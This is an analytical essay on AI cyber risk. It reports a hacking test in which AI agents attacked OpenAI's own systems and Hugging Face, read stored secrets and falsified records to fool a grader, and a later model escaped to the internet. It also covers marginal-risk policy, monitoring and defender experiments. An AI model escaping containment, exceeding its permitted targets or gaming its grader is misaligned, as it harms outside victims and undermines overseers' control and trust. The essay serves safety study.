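A third alert on 19 July led to the connection. By then, agents were breaking further into OpenAI's own systems. Some ran on a different internal model and used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the package store. The first steps to stop the tests came about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of a machine through a publicly known Linux flaw that OpenAI had not yet fixed there.

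While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. It contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so it could cancel them, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's package store in its own evidence, according to a timeline the blogger Willison compiled from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

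People had already investigated the first two alerts and found something real, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem. On 27 June they let the run continue. On 5 July they fixed the store but resumed testing within two days, without dealing with the agents' habit of working together. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the alerts may have seemed less serious than they would have on a company's public servers. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs could have prompted a faster response.

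OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of what agents write in their reasoning. It claims that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but the alert of 27 June came much earlier and did not prevent the attack. A new rule may be more important: OpenAI now expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

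### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the attack does not represent how its products behave, because the test ran without the safeguards that customers' models have. It says its classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk output as unsafe, and that its usual product instructions and software can cut a model's tendency to attack out-of-bounds systems to less than a hundredth of the rate in the test. It also says its "auto-review" feature, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on.

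The claim about classifiers is plausible. Wijk and colleagues also think classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they did not investigate this. But classifiers offer little protection against a model that attacks a real company during a hacking test, because developers turn them off for such tests. OpenAI could keep auto-review on during these tests if auto-review can tell a permitted attack on the test target from a forbidden one on a real company.

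OpenAI describes its results on product instructions and auto-review as preliminary, and it obtained them after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough with so many agents. If it had left, very roughly, seven attackers instead of 700, they would have found and shared less. But a single agent found both the 14 logins and the first way to get secrets out of Hugging Face's servers.

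### A better defender or a quieter attacker

Hugging Face might have done better with a frontier model that was willing to help, but it is hard to tell from the incident how much better. The refusals came during the analysis, so the most direct benefit would have been a faster or fuller reconstruction of the attack. A stronger model might also have found the weaknesses in Hugging Face's data processing before the agents did, but someone would still have had to point it at the right code and install the fixes in time. OpenAI lost control of its package store twice even though it had models as strong as the ones attacking it.

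The agents also made the investigators' work easier by not trying very hard to hide from people. Those that wanted to falsify their records were trying to fool the automatic grader. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain false entries, and all the ones that Wijk and colleagues noticed were small, obvious experiments, though more careful falsification would have been harder to see. The agents encrypted many of their commands at Hugging Face, but they left logs on their outside base and tens of thousands of messages in OpenAI's storage.

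An attacker that wanted to stay hidden would try not to leave such a record. It might also use one agent instead of 700 and work slowly enough to avoid setting off several alerts in one weekend. Hugging Face's system detected this intrusion by connecting several signals, and a quieter attacker would have produced fewer of them. GLM-5.2 would then have had much less to analyze, and a model five months behind the frontier might not have been good enough to infer what was missing.

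## Does marginal-risk reasoning still work when the model is the attacker?

People who want to release a powerful model can argue that its marginal risk, the harm the release would add, is small because attackers already have something nearly as good. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) turned this reasoning into a procedure for assessing open-weight models. It argues that people kept disagreeing about these models partly because many studies showed that a model could help with something harmful but didn't examine whether people could already do it another way. For example, a model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can a web search.

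The procedure has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of that risk exists without the model.
3. List the defenses that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, given those defenses.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever it adds.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that none of the six showed by itself that open models had made society less safe, but they didn't conclude that the six were wrong.

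Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to automated searches for software flaws. Attackers and defenders both had tools for this before language models. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used an open model for these searches, so they judged the marginal risk to be low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake intimate images, because open models had made it much easier to produce images of a particular person and the defenses were poor.

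The cyber finding is out of date because open-weight models can now build working exploits, but its list of assumptions is still useful. One assumption is that defenders "will continue to have better access" to the best tools for finding flaws. The low estimate of marginal risk therefore relied partly on the frontier-lead assumption.

### Why a substitute makes the marginal risk small

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a new model's weights. It expects cyberattacks to cause $105 million of harm next year if it publishes them and $100 million if it doesn't, so the marginal risk is $5 million.

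The marginal risk is small because attackers have a substitute. With the new model they would do $30 million of harm. Without it, the same attackers would use an older model and do $25 million. The other $75 million comes from attacks that need neither model. In general,

M = G − S

where M is the marginal risk, G is the harm attackers do with the new model, and S is the harm they would have done with a substitute. If there were no substitute, S would be zero and the marginal risk would be the full $30 million.

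The best evidence for a large S is a downloadable model that is nearly as good, usually one that matches the frontier models of four to seven months earlier. A hosted model is a weaker substitute because its developer can block misuse.

A large S also means that defenders have only a small lead. A developer can't consistently claim both that its new model gives defenders a long head start and that publishing the model today would add almost no risk. It can make the two claims at different times, if it gives the model to defenders first and publishes it once attackers have caught up.

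Marginal-risk calculations can also leave out harm that several developers cause together. In the example, the new model's developer counts $5 million of harm. The older model's developer could argue that its own model adds none, because attackers would switch to the new one. Both calculations are correct, but there would be $30 million less harm if neither model were available, so the two developers together leave out $25 million.

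### Safety rules that depend on competitors

The marginal-risk section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, covers the case where another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI then "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

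When OpenAI published the framework, it shortened this to "we may adjust our requirements", a line that drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, takes into account the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

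The 2025 text may not apply for much longer. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic once had a stricter rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic was to pause if it could not put adequate measures in place. The policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also set conditions for halting development.

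Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July, justifies the change on the grounds that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet.

The new policy lets Anthropic defend a decision partly on marginal grounds, but Anthropic must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the decision without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model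 poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. In the example, that would mean reporting the $30 million as well as the $5 million.

Competitors can also make Anthropic's rules stricter. If every competitor with a comparably advanced model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them or delay its own model until it can. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay the model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.

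Both companies use fixed baselines elsewhere. OpenAI gives a category of capability its closest attention only if, among other things, it allows harm that was impossible with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons compares a new model with the best AI of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a new model doesn't look safer because competitors have released dangerous models. In the invented case, the baseline would be $75 million, and the new model would add $30 million.

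### When nobody chose the target

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as added harm from "intentional misuse" and exclude AI takeover scenarios from their analysis. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* uses the same phrase when it applies the idea to cyberattacks. The attack on Hugging Face falls outside both definitions because nobody was misusing the models to attack the company.

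Marginal-risk reasoning still works if we apply it to a different decision. OpenAI had no plan to release the internal model that did most of the attacking, so the decisions that mattered were to train it and then to run many copies of it in a hacking test without the usual classifiers.

A criminal who can't get one model looks for another because the criminal still wants the money. If OpenAI had not run its test, the model would not have looked for another way into Hugging Face. S is therefore zero and M equals G. If a developer expects a test to cause $30 million of harm, the marginal risk is $30 million even when criminals have equally good models, because the criminals' attacks happen whether or not the test goes ahead.

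Strictly, S may be slightly above zero. The agents used logins that were already exposed online, and a criminal might have found the same logins the next month. After the attack, the company also closed weaknesses that someone else might have exploited. But S depends on how likely another attacker was to exploit those weaknesses before anyone fixed them, and we can infer little about that from the existence of a rival model.

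OpenAI's framework lists refusals and account checks as safeguards against "a malicious user", and restricted permissions and close oversight as safeguards against "a misaligned model". But its marginal-risk clause applies to a whole area of capability, such as cybersecurity, without distinguishing between the two.

If a competitor publishes a capable hacking model, OpenAI could reasonably refuse fewer hacking requests, because the people it turns away can use the other model. It would have no similar reason to weaken the sandbox around its own unreleased models, because the competitor's release wouldn't make an escape less harmful. The clause's condition about overall risk should rule out weakening the sandbox, as long as whoever applies it considers the two kinds of safeguard separately.

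Whether a model has been released still determines much of what these policies cover. In a separate document written to meet California and EU law, OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones. The *Preparedness Framework* also defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face was far below that threshold, so a developer could follow a policy on severe harm and still expose other companies to attacks of this size.

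### Substitutes and independent accidents

A second invented case shows why a competitor's model doesn't cancel the risk from one's own. Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance every year that one of their models causes a serious incident. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent

If one developer stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. If the attacker were instead a criminal who could use any of five equally good models, withdrawing one would not change the chance of an attack.

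The drop in the chance of at least one incident, from 41 to 34 percent, understates the benefit of removing the developer's 10 percent risk, because in some years another developer would have had an incident anyway. Two incidents normally do more harm than one, so the expected number of incidents is a better measure. It falls from 0.5 to 0.4 a year, reflecting the full 10 percent risk removed.

Real incidents are not independent. Kapoor and colleagues warn that many products relying on one model can all fail together. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that threatened a large share of the world's computers because so many used the same kinds of processor. AI developers have a similar problem when they share software or a test contractor. In 2026, one contractor's faulty exercises led to break-ins by models from four leading developers.

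Suppose that in a given year there is a 5 percent chance that a shared fault causes an incident at every developer, and that each developer's own mistakes bring its total risk back up to 10 percent:

| | Five developers | Four developers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one incident, independent causes | 41% | 34% |
| At least one incident, partly shared cause | 28% | 23% |
| Expected number of developers with an incident, either case | 0.5 | 0.4 |

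With a shared cause, a year without any incident is more likely, but every developer can have an incident in the same year. One developer's decision to stop still prevents the same expected number of incidents. A better contractor could prevent more, because correcting the shared fault would help all five developers.

The 10 percent figure is only for illustration. Judging by the break-ins of 2026, the yearly risk of a less serious incident is probably much higher.

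### Three replies from developers

A developer's model that attacks someone adds a victim, even if a competitor's model will attack somebody else anyway. The developer has a stronger argument for continuing if stopping would cause the competitor to do more, which is close to Anthropic's argument about pausing alone.

Suppose a careful developer stops some work and a fraction f of it moves to a competitor whose risk per unit of work is k times as high. Stopping increases the total risk if

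f × k > 1

If the competitor is three times as risky, stopping increases the total risk when more than a third of the work moves to that competitor. That could happen during a long pause if customers and researchers leave. It is less likely when a developer stops a hacking test of its own internal model, because no competitor will run that test instead. The argument therefore gives OpenAI more reason to keep training than to keep running an unsafe test.

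Caution can also spread between companies. Under Anthropic's commitments on competitors, strong safety measures at every rival would oblige it to match them.

Developers can also reply that testing finds flaws, which somebody then fixes. After agents exploited a flaw in OpenAI's package store, OpenAI reported it to the software's maker. OpenAI also learned a lot from the attack about how its models behave in groups. A developer that skipped testing and released the model anyway could do far more harm. These benefits are real, but they don't reduce the marginal risk. They have to be weighed against that risk, and Kapoor and colleagues say their procedure doesn't do this.

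Most of these benefits also don't require a test from which the model can reach strangers' computers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now has its strongest models try to escape from research systems cut off from the internet. This lets OpenAI learn about weaknesses in its containment with less danger to anyone outside. Some tests are less realistic without a live connection, which is why AISI allowed one, so the developer has to decide how much that realism is worth.

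One can still argue that defenders lose a useful tool if a developer does not build or run the model. That loss is serious when the model would help defenders find flaws before criminals do. But the argument hardly applies to the internal model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not plan to give it to defenders, although lessons from it might have improved later products.

A short pause hurts defenders much less than giving up the model would. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, as in the earlier formula, a two-week delay in release leaves a defender who adopts new models immediately about 7 percent less capable during those two weeks. For an organization that takes six months to adopt a new model, its own slowness matters more than the pause. The harm grows if the pause lasts for months or if attackers keep getting better models in the meantime.

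### Pausing in order to run a model differently

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show a developer treating running a model as a risk in itself. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

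On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. The framework requires safeguards during development at that level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls. By 18 August some of the work met the new standard, but a significant amount was still paused.

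The changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model in training used a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The pauses show that a company with strong competitors could stop, though OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. They don't prove that OpenAI accepts the argument about substitutes, because it had other reasons to pause, including its reputation and the chance of a lawsuit.

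It mostly used the time to change how it runs its models. It isolated untrusted code more strictly, removed some shared services and monitored more of what the models did. Marginal-risk reasoning works well for comparing ways of running a model, because the developer can estimate the harm with and without a precaution and doesn't have to guess what its competitors will do. Kapoor and colleagues allow for such comparisons, since their baseline can be either the world as it is or a different form of release.

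OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation it monitors. Suppose a hacking test needs $1 million of computation, so monitoring it costs $200,000, and a serious incident would cost $10 million. Monitoring is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an incident by more than two percentage points, say from 10 percent to below 8. The $10 million has to include the victim's losses, which a developer could easily leave out because it might never pay them.

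OpenAI has some evidence of how much monitoring helps. It replayed the records of the July attack and claims its new system would have caught the attack more than a day earlier, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, but OpenAI already knew what to look for.

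The September escape is better evidence because it was a live incident. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Monitoring worked quickly after isolation had failed, which is a good reason to use both. But a model can do a lot in 18 minutes, and the review was only starting. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order, but a person or an automatic system still has to give that order.

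These comparisons can mislead a developer that leaves out the option of not running the model. If a test has a 10 percent chance of causing a serious incident without monitoring and a 5 percent chance with it, monitoring is clearly better, but 5 percent may still be too high. The developer could avoid that risk entirely by not running the test, so it also has to decide whether the test's benefits justify the risk.

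OpenAI has started to ask for an argument of this kind. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation, though OpenAI admits it can't yet make one as rigorous as aviation's. A competitor's weaker safeguards would not help such an argument, because they are not evidence that OpenAI's own run is safe.

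The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of a model inside or outside the company (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). A hacking test like the one in July could therefore fall outside them, although OpenAI's new monitoring rules do apply to such tests. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before its release.

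## Which advantages do defenders keep without a better model?

When an attacker's model is as good as the defender's, any advantage the defender still has comes from its position. The defender owns the code and the network, can work on both before an attack starts, and may be able to run more copies of the model. It can also choose designs that are hard to break whatever model the attacker uses. Not every defender has these advantages, and an attacker can sometimes gain them during the attack.

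### Access to code and configuration

A defender can give its model the source code of its programs and its server settings. An attacker usually has to work these out from the outside, so even if both sides use the same model, the defender's copy starts with more information about the defender's systems.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used several frontier models to probe a copy of the institute's own research platform. The copy had the same defenses as the real platform but no real data. In one approach, a coding agent reviewed the source code. In another, an autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that should have been off limits. In the third, a security expert steered the model and approved each action.

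Reviewing the source code was the easiest approach to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. It also took the most staff time, because many of the reported flaws were harmless or deliberate design choices, and only experienced engineers could tell which. The other two approaches both found a real mistake that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. One model found it for less than £150, although exploiting it took five separate steps and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed it.

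The best finding came from probing a running system. An attacker with a stolen researcher login could have run the same search at the same price. AISI's advantage was that it could safely attack a realistic copy before anyone else did, then fix what it found.

A company that writes its own software and keeps the code private benefits most from inside knowledge. A company that buys its software often can't read the code and has to rely on the supplier to check it. Attackers and defenders can both read open-source code, but only the defender knows how it has set the software up. Attackers can also steal inside knowledge, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did when they downloaded four private code repositories.

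### Time to prepare

A defender can prepare for years before anyone attacks, but at parity it can't use that time to search for flaws with the new model, because the attacker gets an equally good model at the same time. With L at zero, d + r < L cannot hold, so some flaws that only the new model can find will still be open when the attacker starts looking.

Preparation that doesn't depend on the new model is still worthwhile. The bank can remove services it doesn't need, replace default passwords and separate its payment system from its office computers long before the model exists. If it has done this, a flaw the attacker finds on the first day may be of no use to them.

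Attackers can prepare too. Governments and criminal groups are widely believed to collect zero-days in common software for later use, so they may have a way in before they pick a victim. An autonomous attacker is less likely to have prepared for a particular target. The agents in July had no plan to attack Hugging Face when their test began, but they needed only a few days to do it.

### Does more searching help attack or defense?

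Better models let both sides search for flaws more thoroughly. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask who benefits when both sides increase their effort together. In their model, a system has N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them, and the defender enough to find D. The attacker gets a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has not found. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of zero-days is

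A × (N − D)/N

The number of zero-days an attacker can expect is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. Suppose a system has 50 flaws and both sides put in the same effort. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 4.5 zero-days, because the two sides will rarely find the same flaw. If each finds 25, the attacker can expect 12.5. The number then falls to 4.5 when each finds 45, and to zero when each finds all 50. More effort by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

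Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border helps little, because invaders can go around it. Doubling the spending closes the gap, so the second half of the money adds far more protection than the first.

The model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search and that finding the last flaw takes no more effort than finding the first. Neither is true of most software. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern holds even if flaws get harder to find as the search goes on. New flaws are a bigger problem, because the defender wins in the long run only if it finds flaws faster than programmers add them. If a browser gets a new version every month, its defender may never come close to finding all the flaws.

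The expected number of zero-days can also make the defender's position look better than it is, because an attacker may need only one. Suppose the attacker finds each of the 50 flaws with probability 0.5, and the defender has independently fixed each one with probability f. The chance that the attacker finds at least one open flaw is

1 − (1 − 0.5 × (1 − f))^50

| Chance that the defender has fixed a given flaw | Open flaws the attacker finds, on average | Chance that it finds at least one |
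|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | Over 99.9999% |
| 90% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 99% | 0.25 | 22% |
| 99.8% | 0.05 | 5% |

Fixing 90 percent of flaws instead of 50 percent removes four-fifths of the attacker's opportunities but hardly changes the chance that at least one remains. Almost all of the benefit comes from fixing the last few flaws. A defender that has used AI to fix most of its flaws may therefore see no fall in successful attacks for some time, even if it is on its way to being much safer. An open flaw doesn't guarantee a break-in, since the attacker still has to build a working attack and may need several flaws in a row.

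### When both sides find the same flaws

The table assumes that the two searches are independent, but if both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools might have this effect and say that it would favor the defender, because in their model a flaw that both sides find does no harm. But their model has a single round, so it leaves out which side finds the flaw first. That order matters because a real flaw is dangerous until users have installed the fix.

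Suppose the bank and the criminal group use the same model, and it finds the same 25 of 50 flaws for both. If the bank searches first and finishes its repairs, the group finds nothing it can use, but if the group searches first, it has 25 ways in. Similar models help whoever searches first, though a defender also needs time to finish repairs.

The overlap has to be nearly complete to protect the bank. If the group has a 10 percent chance of finding each of the 25 flaws the bank missed, it has a 93 percent chance of finding at least one. At 1 percent per flaw, that chance falls to 22 percent. Two searches with the same model can easily differ by more than this, because one side may use better tools or run the model for longer. A defender can get closer to full coverage by searching repeatedly and with several models. AISI found in its exercise that different models had different strengths.

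### More computing power and more copies

A defender that can afford more computing power than its attacker can run more searches with the same model. Large technology firms have this advantage over most criminals, but small companies don't. Nobody outside a frontier developer can count on it against that developer's own internal model. OpenAI, for example, launched tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

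Extra computing power may also be more useful for some tasks than for others. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested the same models on attack and defense. The attack tasks were 39 hacking puzzles. The defense tasks were 31 questions about recorded attacks on a fictional company, which an agent answered by searching the company's logs. Agents could usually spend up to $2.10 on each task. The researchers then used the records to calculate what each model would have scored if it had stopped at $0.80.

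| Model | Gain in hacking from spending above $0.80, in percentage points | Gain in investigation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 4.0 |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that attack improves with spending, while investigation depends more on choosing the right searches. The first two models fit this conclusion, but GPT-5.5 does not. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results can't test the claim about attack, because its spending limit on the hacking puzzles was only $0.75. The clearest evidence for the conclusion comes from a separate run in which the researchers doubled DeepSeek V4 Flash's investigation budget to $4.20. The model used its tools about 500 more times, but its score rose only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent.

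Opus 4.8 may have gained little in investigation because it already scored 91 percent at $0.80, compared with 56 percent in hacking. The investigation questions have also been public for years, and some models seem to have learned the answers. Without any logs, Opus 4.8 earned 50 percent of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55 percent.

Even if the conclusion is right, it applies to investigating an attack afterward. A defender can also use its computing power to attack its own systems. This is the same task the attacker faces, and more computing power should help just as much. The defender still has to spend resources checking everything, a problem CNAS raised.

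### Control of the network

The owner of a network can change its passwords, disconnect machines and see what happens on them. An intruder normally has to find its way around and avoid notice. AISI's best-known tests of hacking ability leave out the owner's advantage.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By May, Mythos Preview had also become the first model to complete a second network, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports.

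These networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the models were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, the last of which is the theft of data from a protected database. A real defender could interrupt the attack before any of these milestones.

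Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, added defenders to simulated networks and used Opus 4.6 on both sides. The attacking agent knew only where to enter. The defending agents had full control of the machines they were protecting. In one set of tests, each lasting an hour, the attacker tried to collect flags hidden on the machines:

| Defense | Flags taken, network of 6 machines | Flags taken, network of 30 machines |
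|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

One agent with control of the whole network did as well as 30 separate agents and cost less than $3 to run. On the small network, it secured all six machines within three minutes, while the attacker needed 29 minutes to take its first flag when there was no defender. An agent that protected only one machine made little difference, because the attacker went around it.

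Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested a much weaker model, alias2-mini, as the defender. It captured no flags as an attacker but matched Opus 4.6 as a defender in these tests. This suggests that control of the network can matter more than model quality, at least when the defender's job is to close well-known gaps.

However, on the network of 30 machines the defenders succeeded by blocking so much traffic that nobody could reach any of the servers. A company that did this would also halt its own business. The defenders did less well on a more realistic company network, even with a 30-minute head start. Opus 4.6 reduced the number of machines the attacker took over by 45 percent and slowed the attacker by a factor of three. Alias2-mini locked itself out and failed to change the passwords, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as when nobody was defending. Alias Robotics, the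 company that led the research, makes alias2-mini, so it has an interest in the more flattering results.

### Defending without shutting everything down

An earlier experiment measured how much harder defense becomes when services have to stay available. In *Cybersecurity AI* (October 2025), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported 23 matches between two teams of AI agents. Each team used one agent to defend its own machine and another to break into the other team's identical machine. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent started with only the address of its target.

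Each match lasted 15 minutes, and the platform regularly checked whether each team's services still worked. The 23 matches gave 46 results for each side:

| Outcome | Share of 46 |
|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw and kept its services fully available | 23.9% |
| Defender did both, and nobody broke in | 15.2% |

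By the loosest standard, defense was almost twice as successful as attack. That advantage disappeared when defenders also had to keep everything running, because they often broke a service while trying to protect it. Some changed settings unrelated to the flaw.

The figures in the last two rows don't differ significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent, which Balassone and colleagues describe as near parity. With so few matches, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the sides were equal. The true difference between attackers and defenders who kept their services available could plausibly be anything from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favor to 22 in the attackers'. The short matches probably hurt attackers, who rarely had time to complete a long attack. People also had to redirect the agents at times.

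The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a defender could fix one flaw and still lose its machine through another. The last row is therefore closest to what a company would want, though it includes matches in which the attacker simply failed to find a way in. Still, the fall from 54.3 to 23.9 percent is large. It happens because the defender has to keep its services running and an attacker with the same model doesn't, which is also true outside the contest.

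### Designs that need several independent failures

A defender can set up several barriers that an attacker must get past, so that one mistake doesn't expose the whole system. A bank might separate its website from its payment system, require a second proof of identity to move between them, and need a person's approval for large transfers. These barriers help against a model of any strength, provided that they don't share a weakness.

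*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 attacks by Opus 4.6 on two simulated networks. The defender was Opus 4.6 in half of the attacks and alias2-mini in the other half, and it always started 30 minutes early. All ten attacks succeeded on a company network where an intruder could move easily from one machine to another, while all ten on a military network with strong internal barriers failed or ended in stalemate.

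When Opus 4.6 was both attacker and defender, the attacker took over two to eight machines on the company network and none on the military one. In the run where it took over only two, the defender had already changed the passwords, and the attacker got no further than the firewalls. Balassone and colleagues still count that run as a success for the attacker.

The paper concludes that the network's layout decided the outcome, not the quality of the defending model. The experiment can't establish this, because it included only two networks and they differed in other ways. On the company network, important systems already had passwords that were easy to exploit. In earlier tests with no defender, an attacker needed about four hours to take over the whole company network and about 48 to take over the military one. The attackers in this experiment had about five and a half hours. The defending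 model also mattered more than the win-loss record suggests, since the attacker took 6 to 12 machines on the company network when alias2-mini was defending.

But the barriers clearly provided much of the protection on the military network. In one run, the network's design kept the attacker out through more than 80,000 password guesses, even though the defender never noticed them or responded.

How much protection each barrier adds depends partly on whether the defender responds. Suppose there are three barriers, and each attempt at one has a one-in-five chance of success. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, only one run in 125 gets through all three. If the attacker keeps its progress after a failure, it needs about five attempts per barrier, or 15 in total. A defender that detects and removes intruders brings the attacker closer to the first case, where each failure means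 starting over.

The barriers also need to fail independently. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the attacker took over the defender's management software and used it to control the machines. The central control that let one agent protect 30 machines in the earlier experiment can also let an attacker take over all of them. A defender could reduce this risk by giving its management software separate credentials and requiring a second approval for major changes, though this would slow its response.

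A strong model can find a path through several barriers if each has a mistake in it. A model found all five steps needed to exploit the weakness in AISI's platform. Barriers force the attacker to do more work and give the defender more chances to notice the attack, but they are not much use if all of them are badly configured.

### Decoys

A decoy is a fake server, file or login that looks useful to an intruder. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any contact with it is a strong sign of an attack. It can also keep the attacker busy somewhere harmless. Frazer-Nash (2025), an engineering consultancy, describes military research on AI systems that create such deceptions during an attack, but this work is still at the proof-of-concept stage.

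Any organization can use simple decoys, because they cost little and don't need a strong model. They exploit the defender's knowledge of which parts of its network are real. An attacker with an equally good model may learn to recognize badly made decoys, so they have to resemble the defender's real systems. An attacker can also avoid anything it wasn't specifically looking for, but then it will explore more slowly and may miss real opportunities.

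Decoys should work well against a swarm of agents that, like the one in July, tries everything and shares what it finds. There is little evidence yet about how well they work against a frontier model. The defending agents in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiments could set up decoys, but the experiments compared where the agents were placed and don't show how much a decoy adds.

### Formal verification

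Formal verification gives the defender an advantage that doesn't shrink as the attacker's model improves. If a proof shows that a program never reveals one customer's data to another, an attacker can't find an input that makes it do so, even with a far better model than the one that wrote the proof.

An attacker can still exploit whatever the proof doesn't cover. The specification may omit something important, or the proof may depend on the hardware and surrounding software working correctly. A thief with a valid password could also take data from a verified program, because the program is supposed to give it to anyone who has the password. The exposed logins that helped the agents get into Hugging Face would have been a problem even if every program there had been verified.

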